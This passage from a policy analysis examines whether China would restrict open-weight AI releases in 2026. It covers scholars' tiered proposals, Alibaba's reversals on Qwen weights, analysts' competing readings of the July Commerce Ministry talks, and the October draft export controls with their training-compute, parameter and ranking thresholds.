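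Cheung and Wang trace the idea of tiers to an article on open-source models that Zhou Hui, leader of the CASS drafting group, published in 2024, and to another that Zhang Linghan wrote with He Jiaxin in 2025. Zhou's article shows that the argument predates R1. Zhang Linghan's matters more, because the law her group drafted in 2024 would have excluded free open-source AI completely. If she wanted tiers for open models a year later, she had become more cautious while critics were supposedly becoming less free to speak. But Cheung and Wang mention her article only in passing, and tiered rules can be very light, so it may not have called for any limit on publishing weights.

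By late July the idea of tiers had reached a national audience. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the logic at about the time Moonshot uploaded K3's weights, which made it far more visible than a law journal would. It is less clear how strongly the account warned about misuse, since Chen's tiers also serve to protect valuable technology.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) also discussed the subject, in a podcast episode published on 10 August. CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) is an outline of the episode, in which the host, Xiao Qian, talked to Chen Tianhao, who teaches public policy and law at Tsinghua, and Li Xiaojian, a doctoral student there who runs a start-up. They spent about seven minutes on the attractions of open models, including whether such models are global public goods, and about four on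 the governance problems that more powerful ones create. Much of the rest was about safety tests and AI agents. The outline lists topics, not opinions, so it is weak evidence that anyone on the programme favoured limits. It does show that an institution that advises the government was discussing the problems of open models two weeks after the release of China's most celebrated model since R1.

None of the accounts mentions a penalty for any of these scholars, although penalties often stay hidden. Mythos may partly explain why they were so direct. The court's roundtable took place a month after Anthropic's announcement. That spring, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe had also argued that the case for regulation could change quickly if models suddenly became much more capable. If Mythos is why people spoke up, their earlier silence probably came more from a lack of concern than from fear of the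 authorities. But academic articles often take months to appear, so Huang may well have written before hearing of Mythos.

### Alibaba closes a model and reopens it

While scholars discussed whether the state should close some models, Alibaba closed some of its own. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute between the company's technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and managers, who cared more about revenue from customers using models on Alibaba's servers. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

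Alibaba later offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model without having the weights. Webster points out that Alibaba is a huge cloud provider, so it has the computers to serve many users and can sell them other services. Alibaba then changed course and published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. It followed Moonshot in asking other companies that host the model for a share of the revenue, so publishing the weights no longer meant giving up as much income.

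None of the accounts reports any penalty or backlash against Alibaba for closing its flagship, though some would be expected if patriotism had made open release compulsory. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed throughout, and Chinese journalists were free to write about Alibaba's internal dispute. But the dispute they described was about money, so the example does not show how the public or the party would treat a Chinese company that withheld its weights because it thought they were dangerous.

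Z.ai also had commercial reasons for openness. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but its product director, Li Zixuan, said that R1 convinced the company's leaders that giving a model away could make the company famous and still bring in business. He added that Americans do not trust a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to release open models to enter the US market.

### How foreign analysts read Beijing's intentions

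*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues at the Asia Society, describes conversations in Shanghai that July. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Alvin Wang Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their weights, and that Alibaba had closed some models for business reasons. DeepSeek, by then partly state-owned, intended to stay open. Graylin concluded that commercial interests did more than politics to keep models open, but that the consensus for openness might be less durable than the companies believed.

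Graylin saw three ways to reconcile their statements with the reports about the Commerce Ministry. The companies might not have known what officials were planning, the government might have been divided, or it might have been considering something narrower than a general move to closed weights. The first explanation is hard to believe for Alibaba, ByteDance or Z.ai, which had reportedly attended the talks, though he does not name the people he spoke to. A fourth possibility is that someone under pressure from the government would not admit it to a visitor from an American think tank.

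Another contributor, Kristy Loke, treats openness as China's strategic narrative, a story the state tells about its place in the world. This is compatible with Graylin's commercial explanation, because DeepSeek can publish weights to attract users and talent, and the government can afterwards present the decision as Chinese generosity, as party commentators did in February 2025. But a government that has built its diplomacy around such a story may want companies to keep releasing weights even after the commercial reasons have gone.

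Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that by "safety" officials mainly meant security and control of information. In his account, companies treated safety as obeying the rules, and few worried about loss of control. Misuse for biological or chemical weapons also received comparatively little attention, though he thought Chinese officials would be more willing to cooperate against bad actors than to discuss loss of control. Paul Triolo heard a different view on the margins of the same conference, where a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Both accounts could be accurate, since a leader's speech can easily differ this much from his regulators' daily work. Graylin's description also helps explain why companies rarely discussed the misuse of open weights, because a company has little reason to raise other dangers if regulators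 check mainly for forbidden content.

Webster, writing in August, thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness against control. He expects it to restrict open releases only if it sees risks that outweigh the benefits and that it cannot reduce in other ways. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to restrictions, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He sees two more likely causes. One is a cyber catastrophe traceable to a Chinese model, which could damage China's reputation as the Covid pandemic did, and the other is a demonstration that a model can help someone develop a new pathogen. Even then, officials might choose milder measures, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

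Cheung and Wang think Beijing is further along and is converging on a system in which companies freely release models with basic capabilities, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Their evidence is the scholars' proposals, CCTV's explanation and the Commerce Ministry talks. They acknowledge that no such system had been written into law. The scholars' proposals are the weakest evidence, because agreement among professors does not commit the ministries, and Geopolitechs had found a year earlier that academic arguments had little influence on officials.

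DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Officials might therefore value open weights despite the risks, since publishing them lets developers around the world improve a model and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to it. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that releasing weights changes little for China's security, because only the United States could run the largest models at a threatening scale and it already has better ones. This argument doesn't address criminals, who can do a good deal of damage with rented computers and a smaller model.

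Webster warns that asking why China has not banned open weights assumes there was good reason to expect a ban. He recalls a professor who compared Western scholars who kept asking when China would become a democracy to people waiting for Godot. The narrowing hypothesis carries a similar risk, because someone who assumes that many Chinese experts must oppose open weights may interpret any silence as a sign of pressure.

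### Misuse or lost technology?

Reports disagree about the Commerce Ministry's motive for the July talks. FDD, a hawkish think tank in Washington, read the talks as a sign of growing concern about the hacking abilities of Chinese models. According to a summary in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the Financial Times instead reported that regulators wanted to keep Western buyers from acquiring China's best technology and most promising start-ups. The ministry had talked to the same three companies about limiting the transfer of key training data.

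The Financial Times had two sources involved in the discussions, and the idea of prosecuting leaks under the National Security Law fits its account better than FDD's. FDD inferred the motive mainly from the resemblance to the American controls on Anthropic. So the July talks are better evidence that officials feared losing technology than that they had accepted the misuse argument against open weights.

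Industry participants reportedly warned regulators against tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. They had good reason to, since Graylin found that Chinese companies earned little from text models at home and depended increasingly on customers abroad.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that addresses both fears by adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The Commerce Ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities. Other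 parts of the draft have more to do with rivals.

| Proposed rule | Effect on misuse | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code | Makes attack tools harder to obtain | Small |
| Ban on exporting models trained on "core data" | Small | Keeps sensitive data in China |
| Limits on exporting AI chip designs | Small | Keep technical knowledge in China |
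| No controls on access through apps, websites and APIs | The company can still cut off abusers | They can use the model but do not get the weights |
| Automatic licences for eligible open-source releases | Criminals can get the weights | Rivals can study the weights |

The last rule the ministries proposed would make publishing weights one of the easiest kinds of export, though someone worried mainly about hackers, or mainly about American competitors, would treat it as the most serious. The most likely reason is that the ministries still valued openness enough to accept both risks, at least for the models they expected to see soon.

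### The October draft and after

The draft sets three thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability among the top ten in the world. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites a Yuyuan Tantian post for these thresholds. K3 exceeds the second, but the controls exclude technology that is already public, so they would affect only K3's successors. R1 would fall well below the parameter limit, but it might have ranked among the world's ten best models in January 2025. In that case, the capability threshold would have covered R1's release, which China was celebrating at the time.

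A ranking of this kind is a poor measure of danger because a model can drop out of the top ten when its competitors improve, yet remain just as useful to a criminal. Models trained on what the government classes as "important data" would face restrictions regardless of size, which has more to do with protecting data than with preventing misuse.

Companies had to start registering certain technology transfers immediately, before the rules were final. On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax had completed the process and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". None of the accounts mentions a test for dangerous capabilities, and six days would have left little time for one. The same month, Z.ai, which had attended the July talks, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model.

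Even so, Chinese companies now had to tell the state about some releases before making them. The requirement resembles the registration of powerful models, including open-source copies, that four Chinese scientists called for in 2023. They wanted it for safety, whereas the draft also serves trade and competition. Registration gives officials a chance to object, and Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could stop the releases, without doing so now. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS likewise saw a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights.

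The draft fits Graylin's third explanation best, since it is much narrower than a ban on open release and doesn't restrict API access. It also gives some support to Cheung and Wang's prediction. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at a Chinese industry think tank, described the controls in Global Times as tiered, with "core" large models in the banned category and "important" ones in the restricted category. But an automatic licence is much milder than the security assessment Chen Bing had wanted for frontier releases. Webster's view that the balance was undecided had also held up well.

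Party media presented the controls as normal. In *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), China Daily quoted a ministry spokesperson who called the revision routine and said "the vast majority" of AI technologies would remain freely exportable. Global Times stressed the need to prevent an outflow of core technology. It quoted Cui Fan, a professor of international trade, who did not want foreigners to "cherry-pick" China's most advanced work. Zhao told the paper that listing some AI technologies would stop them from spreading and help prevent their use to harm national security or international peace.

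Twenty months earlier, commentators on the *People's Daily* website had contrasted Chinese openness with America's "small yard, high fence". Now a party newspaper was defending Chinese restrictions and printing an expert's warning about proliferation. Both newspapers' articles were in English, so they are mainly evidence of what the party wanted foreigners to hear. They also said much less about criminals than about protecting Chinese technology. However, *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that the government cited misuse and the need to keep AI "under human control".

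Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and news searches for November and early December found no final version. It is unclear what makes an open-source release "eligible" for an automatic licence. If eligibility depends only on paperwork, companies can publish a model as dangerous as Mythos once they have registered it. If officials can refuse a release because of what the model can do, China will have adopted the kind of limit that Huang Li proposed.
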